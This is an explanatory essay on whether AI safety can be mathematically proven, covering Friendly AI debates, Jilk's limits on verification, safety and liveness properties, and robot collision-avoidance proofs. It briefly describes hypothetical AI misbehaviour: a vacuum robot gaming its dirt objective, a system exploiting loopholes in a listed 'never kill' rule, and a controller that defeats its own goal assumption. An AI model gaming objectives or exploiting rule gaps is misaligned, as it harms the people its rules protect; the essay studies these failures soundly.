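# Proving that an AI system will stay safe in situations no one foresaw

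## The argument: safety can be known without predicting behaviour

A proof of AI safety would be a mathematical demonstration that an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps to a stated standard of safe conduct in every situation it could meet, including those nobody foresaw when designing it. Engineers already produce such proofs for small, well-understood systems such as the arithmetic circuits in a processor. The idea of doing the same for a machine at least as capable as a person dates from the early 2000s, and older writing on it uses the term "Friendly AI". Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, trace the term to a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind.) They say the term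 refers to advanced AI that acts with human benefit in mind, but that nobody has defined this precisely. "Friendly" is capitalised because it is a technical term, and a Friendly AI need not be friendly in manner or even conscious. From about 2015 most researchers switched to "aligned AI". A MIRI research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, for example, is titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

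It at first seems impossible to prove that an AI system will do no harm if nobody can foresee what it will do. A system that is better than its makers at finding ways to reach a goal will find ways they would not have thought of, so they cannot predict its behaviour. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy concludes that people can build safer AI but never AI that is 100 per cent safe.

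The middle step of Yampolskiy's proof is open to doubt, since someone can predict a program by running a copy of it without becoming any cleverer. Even if the step holds, it follows only that nobody can write out the system's actions beforehand. People can often know that all of a system's possible actions share some property without knowing which actions it will take. For example, nobody can say which whole numbers a stranger will type into a calculator, but anyone can show that if the first is even, its product with any other will be even. Yampolskiy himself writes that people can typically predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing its intermediate steps. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the overall behaviour people can know, and how firmly.

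### From the toaster to the airport

The best-known argument that we can know a lot about an AI system's safety without predicting its behaviour is in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter that Yudkowsky wrote with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a Cambridge handbook. The chapter begins with ordinary engineering. Someone who designs a toaster pictures what the heating element will do to a slice of bread and builds accordingly. The toaster's purpose exists only in the designer's mind, and a cloth put in the slot may catch fire. The engineers of a nuclear reactor work in the same way on a larger scale. They think of particular things that could go wrong, such as a failing valve or a rising core temperature, and make sure that none of them ends in catastrophe. This approach ensures safety only in the situations the designers imagined.

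Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, falls outside this pattern. Its programmers could not store a reply for every position, because chess has far too many positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a more important reason for not relying on stored moves. The programmers were not champions, so a machine that played moves they had chosen would have played no better than they did, and Kasparov would have won. To get a stronger player, they had to give up knowing its moves in advance, but they remained confident that those moves would lead towards positions that the rules of chess count as wins for the machine. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a non-local criterion, because it concerns the distant consequences of a move rather than what the move looks like.

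The argument extends from the chess program to an AI that acts in thousands of different contexts, some of which no human has ever encountered. They argue that there may be no short description of the actions that count as good behaviour for such a system, just as there is no short description of all the ways people get their food. The designer has to specify good behaviour by its results, so that an action is acceptable if its consequences do not harm people. Such a specification only works for a system that works out the consequences of its own actions, which a toaster does not do. Engineers cannot survey every operating context to check that the system behaves safely in each one, so they must check what the system is trying to do.

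Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this puts the engineer in an awkward position. They imagine an aeroplane builder who has no idea whether the plane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. Yet they find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence working on unforeseen problems. A checking procedure that never passes an unsafe AI would separate this guarantee from wishful thinking. Computer scientists call such a procedure a sound verifier, and it may reject some safe systems.

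*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) had made the underlying point earlier with an everyday example. A visitor to a strange city accepts a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot tell which way the friend will go at each junction, but is confident of reaching the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took an entirely different route. Astronomers predict the planets by running a model forward from their present positions, whereas the visitor can predict the destination without such a model, or even knowing where the journey starts. The visitor does need to know that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. Knowing the city is a relation between the driver and the city, and the visitor can believe it holds without knowing any of the streets.

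A companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, distinguishes this kind of unpredictability from noise. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that picks its chess moves at random, giving each move the probability he thinks Kasparov would play it. If his estimates are well calibrated, the machine's moves will surprise him about as often as Kasparov's do. The machine will still play much worse, because it will sometimes pick a terrible move. Surprising moves are therefore no reason to expect a player to win. Yudkowsky expects Kasparov to win because of what he knows about Kasparov's goal and his skill at achieving it.

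Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing special in predicting an outcome without predicting the steps. One commented that nobody can trace a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another said that if a thermostat is set to 20 °C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. To this commenter, that was just what every control system does. A third reader replied that the cases differ, because the odds for each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball ends, but the odds for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out that he wins. That seems right. For anyone who wants a proof, though, the first two comments are more encouraging. If we can know the outcome without knowing the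 steps for something as simple as a thermostat, mathematics may be able to handle at least the simple cases completely.

### What Deep Blue's makers knew

"We can know the outcome without knowing the steps" can mean different things. It can rest on informed judgement, where a person who understands the system's aim and skill thinks the outcome is likely. It can rest on statistics, where someone has counted how often the outcome occurred in many trials under similar conditions and expects the same frequency in further similar trials. Or it can rest on a deductive proof, where the outcome follows logically from a description of the system and its surroundings, without exception as long as the description is correct.

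We have good reason to expect a skilled driver who knows the city to reach the airport, but such drivers sometimes get stuck behind an accident, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than some lesser grandmaster when he would guess the same next move for both. He answers that the belief is the probability he assigns to the final position being a win for Kasparov.

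Deep Blue is no stronger a case. Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim only that its programmers had "justifiable" confidence that its moves would "tend to" lead to a win. An earlier version lost a six-game match to Kasparov in 1996 by four points to two, and the 1997 version lost the first game but won the match by three and a half to two and a half. Twelve games, with an overhaul of the machine halfway through, are too few to establish how often Deep Blue would beat Kasparov, and nobody had proved that it would win.

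Nobody could have proved that a chess program would beat Garry Kasparov without assuming a good deal about him. No program can win every game against every opponent, because if two copies of it played each other, both would have to win, which the rules of chess do not allow. Any theorem that a program will win therefore has to restrict the opponents, and no one has a mathematical description of Kasparov from which his defeat would follow.

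A programmer could prove a smaller claim about a chess program, such as that it never makes an illegal move. The proof would hold however good the program became at finding strong moves, because it would concern only the code that generates the options. In a small enough game one can prove more. Noughts and crosses has a few thousand positions, so a computer can follow every line of play and confirm that a given program never loses. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia on AI alignment, uses the same game to show that a superior player may be unable to surprise anyone in a domain narrow enough to search exhaustively, since even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the game. But checking every position is the toaster method again, with a computer listing the cases instead of a person, and the argument was supposed to cover contexts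 that nobody can list.

The chess example shows that people can have good reason to be confident in a system's result without knowing its moves. The argument also needs to show that this confidence can amount to proof when there are too many situations to check one by one, and the chess example leaves that open. Showing it would take an example with unpredictable actions, unlimited situations and an actual proof, and the thermostat comes close to being one.

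### What a formal proof consists of

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a precisely defined language. Each statement is either an assumption or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of inference, so a computer can check the list line by line. A proof about a machine needs a description of the machine, a specification and a world model. The specification is the desired property, written in the formal language. The world model is the mathematical description of the environment that the proof assumes.

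Take a heater whose controller reads the room temperature once a minute and runs the heater for the next minute only if the reading is below 24 °C. Let the specification be that no reading ever exceeds 25 °C. Let the world model consist of these assumptions:

- the first reading is at most 25 °C, and the sensor is accurate;
- with the heater on, the room warms by at most 1 °C in a minute;
- with the heater off, the room does not warm at all.

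Suppose some reading T is at most 25. If T is below 24, the heater runs, and the next reading is at most T + 1, which is less than 25. If T is 24 or more, the heater stays off, and the next reading is at most T, which is no more than 25. Either way, the next reading is at most 25. Since the first reading was at most 25, every later reading is too.

These two short cases cover an endless number of possible histories, so nobody had to predict when the heater would run. The proof also did not depend on what the heater was trying to do, which exposes a gap in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument. Engineers cannot survey every context, but it does not follow that they must verify the system's aims, because a rule about its conduct, together with a limit on what the world can do, is sometimes enough. It is much less clear whether any such rule could capture "does not harm people" for a machine with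 wide powers, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky may well be right about that case.

The heater proof shows that a description of the world, W, and the design, D, together imply the specification, S. Every proof about a machine in an environment is conditional in this way. It shows what the system does if the world meets certain assumptions. On a hot evening with twenty guests in the room, the temperature may climb to 28 °C with the heater off. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to that evening because one of its assumptions fails.

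The specification can also be wrong. A heater with a cut wire satisfies the one above, but the room freezes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, worried about both kinds of failure in a comment reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*. Researchers could show that a design is safe, and then find that the proof or its formal definition of safety is wrong. He noted that this happens a lot in cryptography.

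A heater's world model takes three lines, but one for an AI acting in the wider world would have to cover people, institutions and physics. Yudkowsky never proposed writing such a model. *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (Goertzel, 2010) and the blog posts around it quote his explanation that the proof would concern the AI's own thinking, inside the highly deterministic environment of a processor, and not physically good outcomes. One would try to prove, roughly, that the AI will try to maximise a specified goal, given its beliefs, and will keep this whole property when it rewrites itself.

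Ben Goertzel, who leads an open-source AGI project called OpenCog, calls such a system internally Friendly and contrasts it with a physically Friendly one, whose effects on the world really are good. The first does not guarantee the second. He suggests that there might be aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000, in which case an internally Friendly AI would bring on a catastrophe. A proof can assume that no such aliens exist, but the theorem should state that assumption. Goertzel adds that even a proof of physical Friendliness is only as reliable as the physics it assumes. A physicist of the 1800s could have proved nuclear weapons impossible from the laws accepted at the time.

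A proof about what happens inside the processor needs a smaller model of the world, but it still needs one. In the same posts, Goertzel sketches a design in which a fixed, separate component scores possible futures against the original goal while the rest of the system learns and changes. He thought one could very likely prove that the system would keep its basic architecture while pursuing that goal, assuming that the scoring component works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He did not write out the proof, and he conceded that most of the difficulty lies in the first assumption, because it is hard to tell how well a fixed scoring component will work as the world changes.

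### Two objections, and the people who raised doubts

One objection is that Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, makes it pointless to talk of proving an AI safe. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. "Never harms anyone" seems to be such a behaviour, in which case no general method can sort the safe programs from the unsafe ones.

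The other objection is that much of the physical world is chaotic. Tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until long-range prediction fails. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want to define good behaviour by its distant consequences. If nobody can predict those consequences, a proof about what the AI does or intends may never establish what happens to people.

Neither objection is new, and people have doubted the project almost since it began. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox set their field the grand challenge of building a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders can check. They report that Hugo de Garis, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel have thought the challenge impossible to meet, or have thought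 that nobody could prove a solution correct even after finding one. Yampolskiy and Fox also take the difficulty seriously, noting that errors multiply as a design grows more complex and that a single bug would void the guarantee.

The three doubters make different arguments. De Garis, an AI researcher who wrote a book in 2005 about a coming conflict over godlike machines, worries about motives. As Goertzel and Pitt summarise it, his argument is that a vastly superhuman mind is extremely unlikely to care about human benefit, given how people treat less intelligent creatures. If that is correct, Friendly AI fails for a reason that has little to do with proof. But the argument is an analogy from one species, and it is weak evidence about a machine whose goals its designers chose.

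Goertzel's position is less clear. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011), which Yampolskiy and Fox cite, is mainly about a proposed AI guardian for humanity. A year later, he and Joel Pitt explained more fully why they doubted that Friendliness could be guaranteed. They argue that a proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the physical environment, it would need a formal description of that too, but the physical world is enormously complex and physics still lacks a complete and consistent theory. Goertzel and Pitt conclude that guaranteed Friendliness is "not achievable", say they would love to be proven wrong, and turn to ways of improving the odds. Their reasons are estimates of difficulty,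 not impossibility theorems. Two years earlier, Goertzel had thought that preserving a goal under limited self-modification was probably not that hard to prove, so his pessimism is mostly about the link between the machine and the world.

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came closest to claiming a real impossibility when he sketched a proof in 2006 that nobody could prove a powerful AI to be Friendly. The blogger Artir, in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* (2016), says that the sketch turned out not to be solid, and distinguishes it from a theorem in Legg's doctoral thesis that does hold. The theorem shows that very powerful prediction algorithms exist but are necessarily complex, and that mathematical analysis cannot discover them. Artir doubts on similar grounds that anyone could prove a superintelligence friendly "everywhere and always", but offers the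 theorem only as an analogy.

A reader replied that the analogy doesn't rule out a conditional proof. Even if nobody can prove that a given AI is powerful, somebody might still prove that if it is powerful, then it is safe. The reader pointed to work at MIRI on idealised agents that can read each other's source code and provably cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. Artir answered that there was still a big gap between results about simple agents in simple games and a proof of friendliness for a full AGI, but he later added a note to the essay saying he had become more optimistic.

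## Choosing what to prove: intentions, actions or outcomes

Anyone trying to prove that an AI system is safe has to choose whether the theorem will be about what the system is trying to do, what it outputs, or what happens in the world as a result. For example, a small computer with a camera and a smoke detector might control a powered fire door in a hospital corridor. A theorem about intentions might be that the computer never decides to shut the door while its records show somebody in the doorway. A theorem about actions might be that the computer never sends the motor a "shut" signal straight after a reading that reports a person. A theorem about outcomes might be that the door never hits anyone.

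Patients and visitors care about the outcome, but to prove a theorem about it, an engineer needs a world model that covers the camera's mistakes, the delay in the motor and the speed at which people walk. Proving the theorem about signals requires only the program and a list of the possible readings. That theorem stays true if the camera is faulty, although the door may still hit someone. Proving the theorem about decisions requires only the part of the program that chooses, and the theorem stays true even if an electrician has swapped the wires for "open" and "shut". Theorems further from the outcome are easier to prove but leave more for other evidence to cover.

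### Rules about actions

Jilk (2016), a critic of the whole project, gives a general way to write down rules for actions in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*. In each cycle, an agent outputs one action *y* from a fixed set *Y* and then receives one input *x* from a fixed set *X*. After *n* cycles, the history is *y*₁*x*₁*y*₂*x*₂…*y*ₙ*x*ₙ. *H* is the set of all possible histories, and a standard of conduct is a subset *G* of *H* that contains the good ones. Since *G* contains whole histories, the same action can be good in one context and bad in another. An agent meets the standard if, after every good history, its next action produces another good history whatever input follows.

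No agent can meet a standard that sometimes leaves it without a good action. Jilk therefore calls *G*, the set of good histories, viable if the empty history is good and every good history leaves the agent at least one action that keeps the history good. An agent that always picks such an action never leaves *G*.

The fire door can output "open" or "shut", and its sensors can report nothing, a person, smoke, or both. A rule never to output "shut" straight after a reading that includes a person is viable, because "open" is always allowed. A rule never to output "open" straight after a reading that includes smoke is also viable, because "shut" is always allowed. But a standard made of both rules is not viable, because it forbids both outputs after a reading of a person and smoke together, so no program can meet it. The designer has to rank the rules, add another action (such as closing slowly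 with an alarm), or assume that people and smoke never appear together. That last assumption would make the theorem easy to prove, but the theorem would not cover a fire with people present.

Jilk's definition contains a slip that matters in practice. As printed, it requires that for every next input there is some good action, which lets the choice of action depend on an input that has not arrived yet. Suppose the fire door instead had to be open if the next reading finds a person and shut if it does not. Each reading has a right position, but the door has to move before the reading arrives, and neither position is right for both. Jilk's proof relies on the stronger condition that an agent needs, which is that a single action is good whatever input comes next. The two conditions are equivalent for rules that depend only on past readings, as the fire door's actual rules do.

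Viability also requires the rule's author to think ahead. If *G* contains every history in which a robot has not yet hit a wall, it contains some in which the robot is already too close and moving too fast to stop. To make *G* viable, the author must remove those histories, which turns "don't hit the wall" into a rule about speed and distance.

Rules about actions are attractive because they apply only up to the point where the program sends its outputs to the motors. Until then, everything is discrete and deterministic as long as the hardware works, so a proof can cover all of it. The difficulty is in writing *G*. "Shut" has an obvious meaning for a door, but for a general-purpose robot somebody would have to specify which combinations of motor movements are good for which patterns of light and vibration. They could only work this out backwards from acceptable outcomes, which requires a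 model of the world after all. Jilk thinks that chaos in physics and the weakness of our models of people rule out any guarantee at that stage. He also proves that no algorithm can check every agent against such a standard, though he accepts that people may still prove that a particular agent meets it.

### Proofs about intentions

If nobody can write *G* for an agent that acts everywhere, it may be better to look at what the agent is aiming for, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued.

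Jilk answers with an example in which a proof of good intentions is worthless. He imagines a machine, the outer agent, that contains a smaller agent. This inner agent receives inputs like any other, but it has only two possible outputs, G, which means that it will choose a good action, and B, which means that it will choose a bad one. Its output has some influence on what the outer agent does, but Jilk deliberately leaves open what that influence is. The standard for the inner agent is only that it always outputs G. Conscientious developers build it to do so and can easily prove that it meets the standard. From the inner agent's point of view, whatever the rest of the machine then does is a mere consequence. The developers now have an agent with provably good intentions, but they don't know whether it will behave well, because that depends on the machinery outside the inner agent.

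Nobody would build this machine, but it shows that a proof about intentions is not enough on its own. Someone must also establish that the inner component labels an action "good" only when it is good, and that the rest of the machine carries out the action chosen. If both hold, a proof about the inner component is very useful. Jilk objects that real proposals prove the easy part and take these two links for granted.

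Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, start from the way engineers already build many robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft, with hardware at the bottom, continuous control above it, and a separate decision-maker on top. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot does the flying, and the decision-maker steps in only when the aircraft needs a new destination or something goes wrong. The decision-maker rarely uses exact sensor values and mostly receives yes-or-no alerts, such as that a temperature has passed a threshold. Its possible states therefore form a discrete set, and a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution of another program, can go through them all. The checker tries every combination of incoming alerts, so nobody has to describe how the world produces them.

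The decision-maker is written in a language with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, which are stored items that the checker can inspect. The central requirement is

B(*p* ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I(*p*)

where B means "the agent believes", ◇ means "at some future time" and I means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving *p* will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend *p*.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to a simulated rescue robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it either believes it has found a human or believes the area is empty. The robot may be wrong, since its sensors can miss somebody under the rubble. If we assume that the sensors reliably detect people and the motors work, a stronger result follows about the world, not just the robot's beliefs: the robot finds the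 human or the area really is empty. Engineers can test that assumption separately.

Researchers could not prove that a satellite always believes it is on its path, because a leaking fuel line can push it off course. They did prove that if it detects it has left the path, it forms an intention to return. One attempted proof failed and exposed a bug: if an order to move elsewhere arrived during a recovery, the satellite could try to go to two places at once. For an unmanned aircraft, they started with the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. They verified that whenever the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it also believes that its own direction is to the right. An aircraft with a jammed rudder and a faulty compass could satisfy this while flying straight ahead.

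Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that nobody will ever have a precise model of the real world, so the most anyone can guarantee is that the agent never knowingly chooses danger. They also point out that regulators certifying an ordinary aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe. One can check whether a decision-maker of this kind will try to do so.

That defence is fair for a satellite, because engineers can analyse its sensors and thrusters by other means. Jilk accepts that the approach is useful in narrow, regulated domains, but objects to extending it to general AI, where nearly all the difficulty lies in connecting the agent's symbols to the world. An agent that believes nothing is dangerous satisfies the formula automatically, even if it is wrong, because the condition "believes that *p* leads to something bad" is never true of it. Fisher and colleagues say that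 someone must separately analyse how accurate the beliefs are, but their article deals only with the agent's choices. The method also needs beliefs that an outsider can read. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a rule that an AI must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful requires a reliable way of extracting its beliefs, which is hard for a system whose inner workings are opaque.

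### What "never kill a human" leaves out

Jilk examines the seemingly simple rule "never kill a human". He grants that the system can tell humans from everything else, but "kill" still has to be defined. A list of killing methods, along with the weapons and poisons they involve, would never be complete, and a system that gains something by a person's death will search for a method that is not on the list. For example, if the list covers guns, knives and toxins, a system that runs a city's power supply could cut off the electricity to a patient's ventilator at home without breaking the rule as defined.

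The other option is to define killing generally, as causing a human's death. This covers the ventilator case, but people can disagree about what counts as a cause. A relative might have forgotten to charge the patient's backup battery, for example. If the system had to cut off either this patient or a hospital, some reasonable people would say it caused a death and others would say it prevented several. Risk raises a similar problem. Every delivery van has some small chance of killing somebody, so a rule against any action that might lead to a death forbids sending out vans. It also forbids keeping them in the depot, because that may delay someone's medicine. In Jilk's terms, the standard is no longer viable.

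Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite several as possible starting points. They also warn about using a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of injuries that hospitals report. A stand-in may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system starts optimising for the stand-in. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. They add that no proof can catch a mistake like this. Proving that a specification captures what people want would require a second formal statement of what people want.

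Engineers who prove outcomes replace "cause" with something they can measure. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) wanted to prove that a robot does not cause collisions. They could not prove that it is never in one, because another vehicle might drive into it while it stands in a corner. They therefore proved that it never collides while it is moving, assuming a known limit on how fast other things can travel. A robot could satisfy this condition by stopping right in front of a lorry, so they also proved a stronger property, that the robot always leaves others enough room to stop. They had to assume a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for the others to prove this.

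Each change brought the formal property closer to what "not to blame" means, though the last one required two more assumptions about the surroundings. This works for collisions, where position and speed capture most of what matters. It is much harder to identify measurements that would do the same for "kill", let alone "harm". For now, the more promising targets are rules whose terms the machine handles directly. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make any pathogen on a given list.

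### Why "never harms" is easier to prove than "does good"

Formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with such proofs, distinguishes two classes of property. A safety property holds if some bad event never happens, and a liveness property holds if some good event eventually happens. For a fire door, never shutting on a person is a safety property, and eventually shutting after a fire starts is a liveness property. "Safety" is narrower here than in "AI safety".

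*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions of safety and liveness properties. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of runs. A program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. The property is a safety property if every run outside the set goes wrong at some definite point, after which no continuation belongs to the set. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run that belongs to the set.

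They then prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained without it. Let *P* be any property, for instance that a robot hits nobody and eventually reaches its charging point. Call a finite run hopeless if none of its continuations is in *P*. Let *S* be the set of runs that have no hopeless beginning, and let *L* be the set of runs that are in *P* or outside *S*.

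- *S* is a safety property, because any run outside it has a hopeless beginning, which nothing later can repair.
- *L* is a liveness property. A finite run that isn't hopeless has a continuation in *P*, and all the continuations of a hopeless one are outside *S*. Either way, some continuation is in *L*.
- A run that is in both *S* and *L* must be in *P*, and every run in *P* is in both.

For the robot, *S* is "hits nobody", and *L* is "reaches the charging point, unless it has already hit somebody".

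Any property of a system's runs can be split into a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. The two need different proofs. To prove a safety property, such as that a heater never takes a room above 25 °C, one shows that the system starts in a safe state and that no single step can take it from a safe state to an unsafe one. To prove a liveness property, one finds a measure of progress, such as the number of steps left, that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever.

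The assumptions differ as well. The heater proof needed only upper limits on how fast the room could warm. Proving that a cold room eventually reaches 20 °C requires a lower limit, such as warming of at least 0.1 °C for every minute the heater is on. A room at 15 °C then gets there within 50 minutes. But something as ordinary as leaving a window open in January can make that assumption false.

Mitsch and colleagues met the same difficulty on a larger scale. Their collision proofs let other objects move in any way below the speed limit. A proof that the robot reaches its goal could not allow that, because an obstacle might keep moving to block each new path. They had to define what interference was acceptable and what counted as progress when a robot must sometimes move away from its goal to reach it. Even for their simplest result, about a robot on a straight line with nothing in the way,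 they had to assume that the target area was large enough for the robot to stop in at its approach speed. They proved that no run overshoots the area and that at least one run enters it, which is weaker than proving that the robot will arrive.

"Never causes harm" is thus easier to prove than "brings about good", because one can check it a step at a time and because it doesn't depend on how the world responds to the system's actions, though "harm" is still just as hard to define.

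### The system that does nothing

A system can satisfy a rule that only forbids things by doing nothing. For example, a fire door that always stays open never shuts on anyone. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) says that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. Jilk's example of an agent whose conduct is easy to verify is one that never outputs anything.

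Doing nothing is more often safe for programs than for physical machines. An aircraft that does nothing in flight crashes, and a fire door that stays open lets smoke through. But many systems are harmless when they do nothing, and a proof of harmlessness alone gives no reason to think such a system is useful.

A safety proof can also be empty because nothing can satisfy the rule. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) notes that one could write "false" as the traffic policy. No behaviour satisfies that policy, so every behaviour that satisfies it is trivially safe. Proving that cars can follow the policy rules this out, and Jilk's viability condition requires something close to that. An inactive system may still meet Jilk's condition, however, because doing nothing may be among the good actions. Excluding it requires a further condition that the system achieve something.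 The same paper suggests, for example, that there should always be another stretch of time ahead in which all the cars are moving. It adds that choosing the exact set of such requirements is a matter of experience or simulation, not a formal process.

Robot engineers have proved safety and liveness together. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) describes a proof that a robot always stays within a set tolerance of its path and below its speed limits (safety), and that at every point it can still drive the rest of the way (liveness). The engineers could reuse much of the work on the safety proof for the liveness proof. Avoiding collisions then depends on someone giving the robot a sensible path.

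A guarantee that something will "eventually" happen is still weak, because no finite amount of waiting can show that the system has broken it. A deadline solves this problem. *Hints and Principles* points out that "a result within two seconds" is a safety property, since the system has violated it if two seconds pass without a result. An inactive system therefore fails the test. But proving that a system will meet a deadline requires stronger assumptions about its surroundings, because an obstacle that blocks it for three seconds would make it miss a two-second deadline.

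Adding a goal to the specification can also fail because the controller may meet the specification without reaching the goal. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) used software that takes a specification and automatically builds a robot controller guaranteed to meet it. The specification requires the controller to keep reaching its goal only if the surroundings behave as assumed, and sometimes the controller can make that assumption false. For example, the designer may assume that the robot's actions eventually succeed if it keeps trying them. A controller that stops trying can prevent this assumption from coming true, and the specification then no longer requires it to reach the goal.

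Conner and colleagues tested several ways of writing such assumptions, on tasks from making coffee to flying a small quadcopter. Some produced controllers that provably met a specification containing a goal but could still enter a loop from which they could not reach the goal. In one kind of loop, the controller no longer started any actions. To catch these failures, the researchers inspect the finished controller as well as the specification. A separate program searches all the controller's reachable states, 677 in their largest case, for dead ends and for loops that cut it off from the goal.

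A controller with 677 states is small enough to search completely, but an AI with wide powers would not be. Nobody has a formal statement of "brings about good" to use as the liveness property for such an AI, either. It may be enough to prove that the system obeys the prohibitions and to test whether it is useful. Mitsch and colleagues say that this combination is often sufficient for practical purposes. Testing suits failures of usefulness because users soon notice a machine that does nothing, and finding this out by trying it usually does little harm.

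## Proving a property for every situation at once

A computer can check a controller with 677 states by visiting every one. It can't do that for a robot rolling down a corridor, because the robot's position and speed vary continuously, which gives it infinitely many possible states. The heater proof relied instead on a condition, "the reading is at most 25 °C", that was true at the start and that every possible step preserved. Computer scientists call such a condition an invariant.

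A proof that no step breaks an invariant starts from an arbitrary state in which the invariant holds and shows that it still holds after any step the world model permits. The proof uses no other fact about the state, so it also applies to states nobody has imagined.

The hard part is usually finding the invariant, because the property people care about is rarely an invariant itself. As with Jilk's viable standards, "has not hit the wall" must be replaced by a stronger condition on the robot's speed and distance from the wall. That condition must rule out contact, and the robot must always be able to maintain it.

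### A robot that always leaves room to stop

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall at v = 2 m/s. Its brakes slow it at b = 2 m/s², its motor can speed it up at no more than A = 1 m/s², and its controller makes a new decision every e = 0.1 s. Mitsch and colleagues worked out when such a robot may safely accelerate.

The robot takes v/b seconds to brake to a stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/2b, which is 1 m here. If D is the distance to the wall, the natural invariant is D > v²/2b, which means the robot always has more room than it needs to stop.

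If the controller decides to accelerate, it cannot change its mind for 0.1 s. In that time the robot covers ev + Ae²/2 = 0.205 m and reaches v + Ae = 2.1 m/s. Stopping from 2.1 m/s takes another 2.1²/4 = 1.1025 m. The robot may therefore accelerate only if it has more than 1.3075 m in front of it. In symbols, the distance is ev + Ae²/2 + (v + Ae)²/2b, which rearranges to

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev).

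If D is not greater than this, the controller must brake, or stay put if the robot is already at rest.

The robot starts at rest some way from the wall, so the invariant holds initially. If it stays at rest, nothing changes. If it brakes, D and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so D remains larger. If it accelerates, it has already passed a test which ensures that D will still exceed the new stopping distance at the end of the 0.1 s. These are the only things the robot can do, so D never reaches zero and the robot never touches the wall.

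Now replace the wall with people, who may walk in any direction at up to V = 1 m/s. A robot that accelerates for 0.1 s and then brakes from 2.1 m/s comes to rest after 0.1 + 2.1/2 = 1.15 s. In that time a person can come at most 1.15 m closer, so the robot needs more than 1.3075 + 1.15 = 2.4575 m. The extra term is V(e + (v + Ae)/b), and the whole requirement becomes

v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + e(v + V)).

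The invariant changes to match: whenever the robot is moving, D > v²/2b + Vv/b.

Nobody had to predict where anyone would walk, because the rule allows for the worst path a person could take. A person may dawdle, double back or head straight for the robot, and may change course at any moment, but all of these paths stay within the area that somebody can reach at 1 m/s.

The theorem guarantees that the robot is at rest before any contact, though a person may still walk into it. The stronger guarantee, that people also have room to stop, requires the robot to allow for their reaction and braking distances. These add one metre for someone who reacts within half a second and then slows at 1 m/s². The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the robot will get anywhere. It needs more than 0.1575 m of clear space to start moving from rest, so a foot 10 cm in front of it will keep it stationary.

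### From the example to real robots

Real robots steer, and their brakes and sensors are imperfect. Mitsch and colleagues studied the dynamic window algorithm, a widely known method of steering around obstacles. It discards every combination of speed and turning rate that would not let the robot stop in time, then picks the remaining one that best serves the robot's goal. They proved that every combination left after the first step is safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the robot chooses among them, so an engineer can replace that part with a much cleverer planner without redoing the proof.

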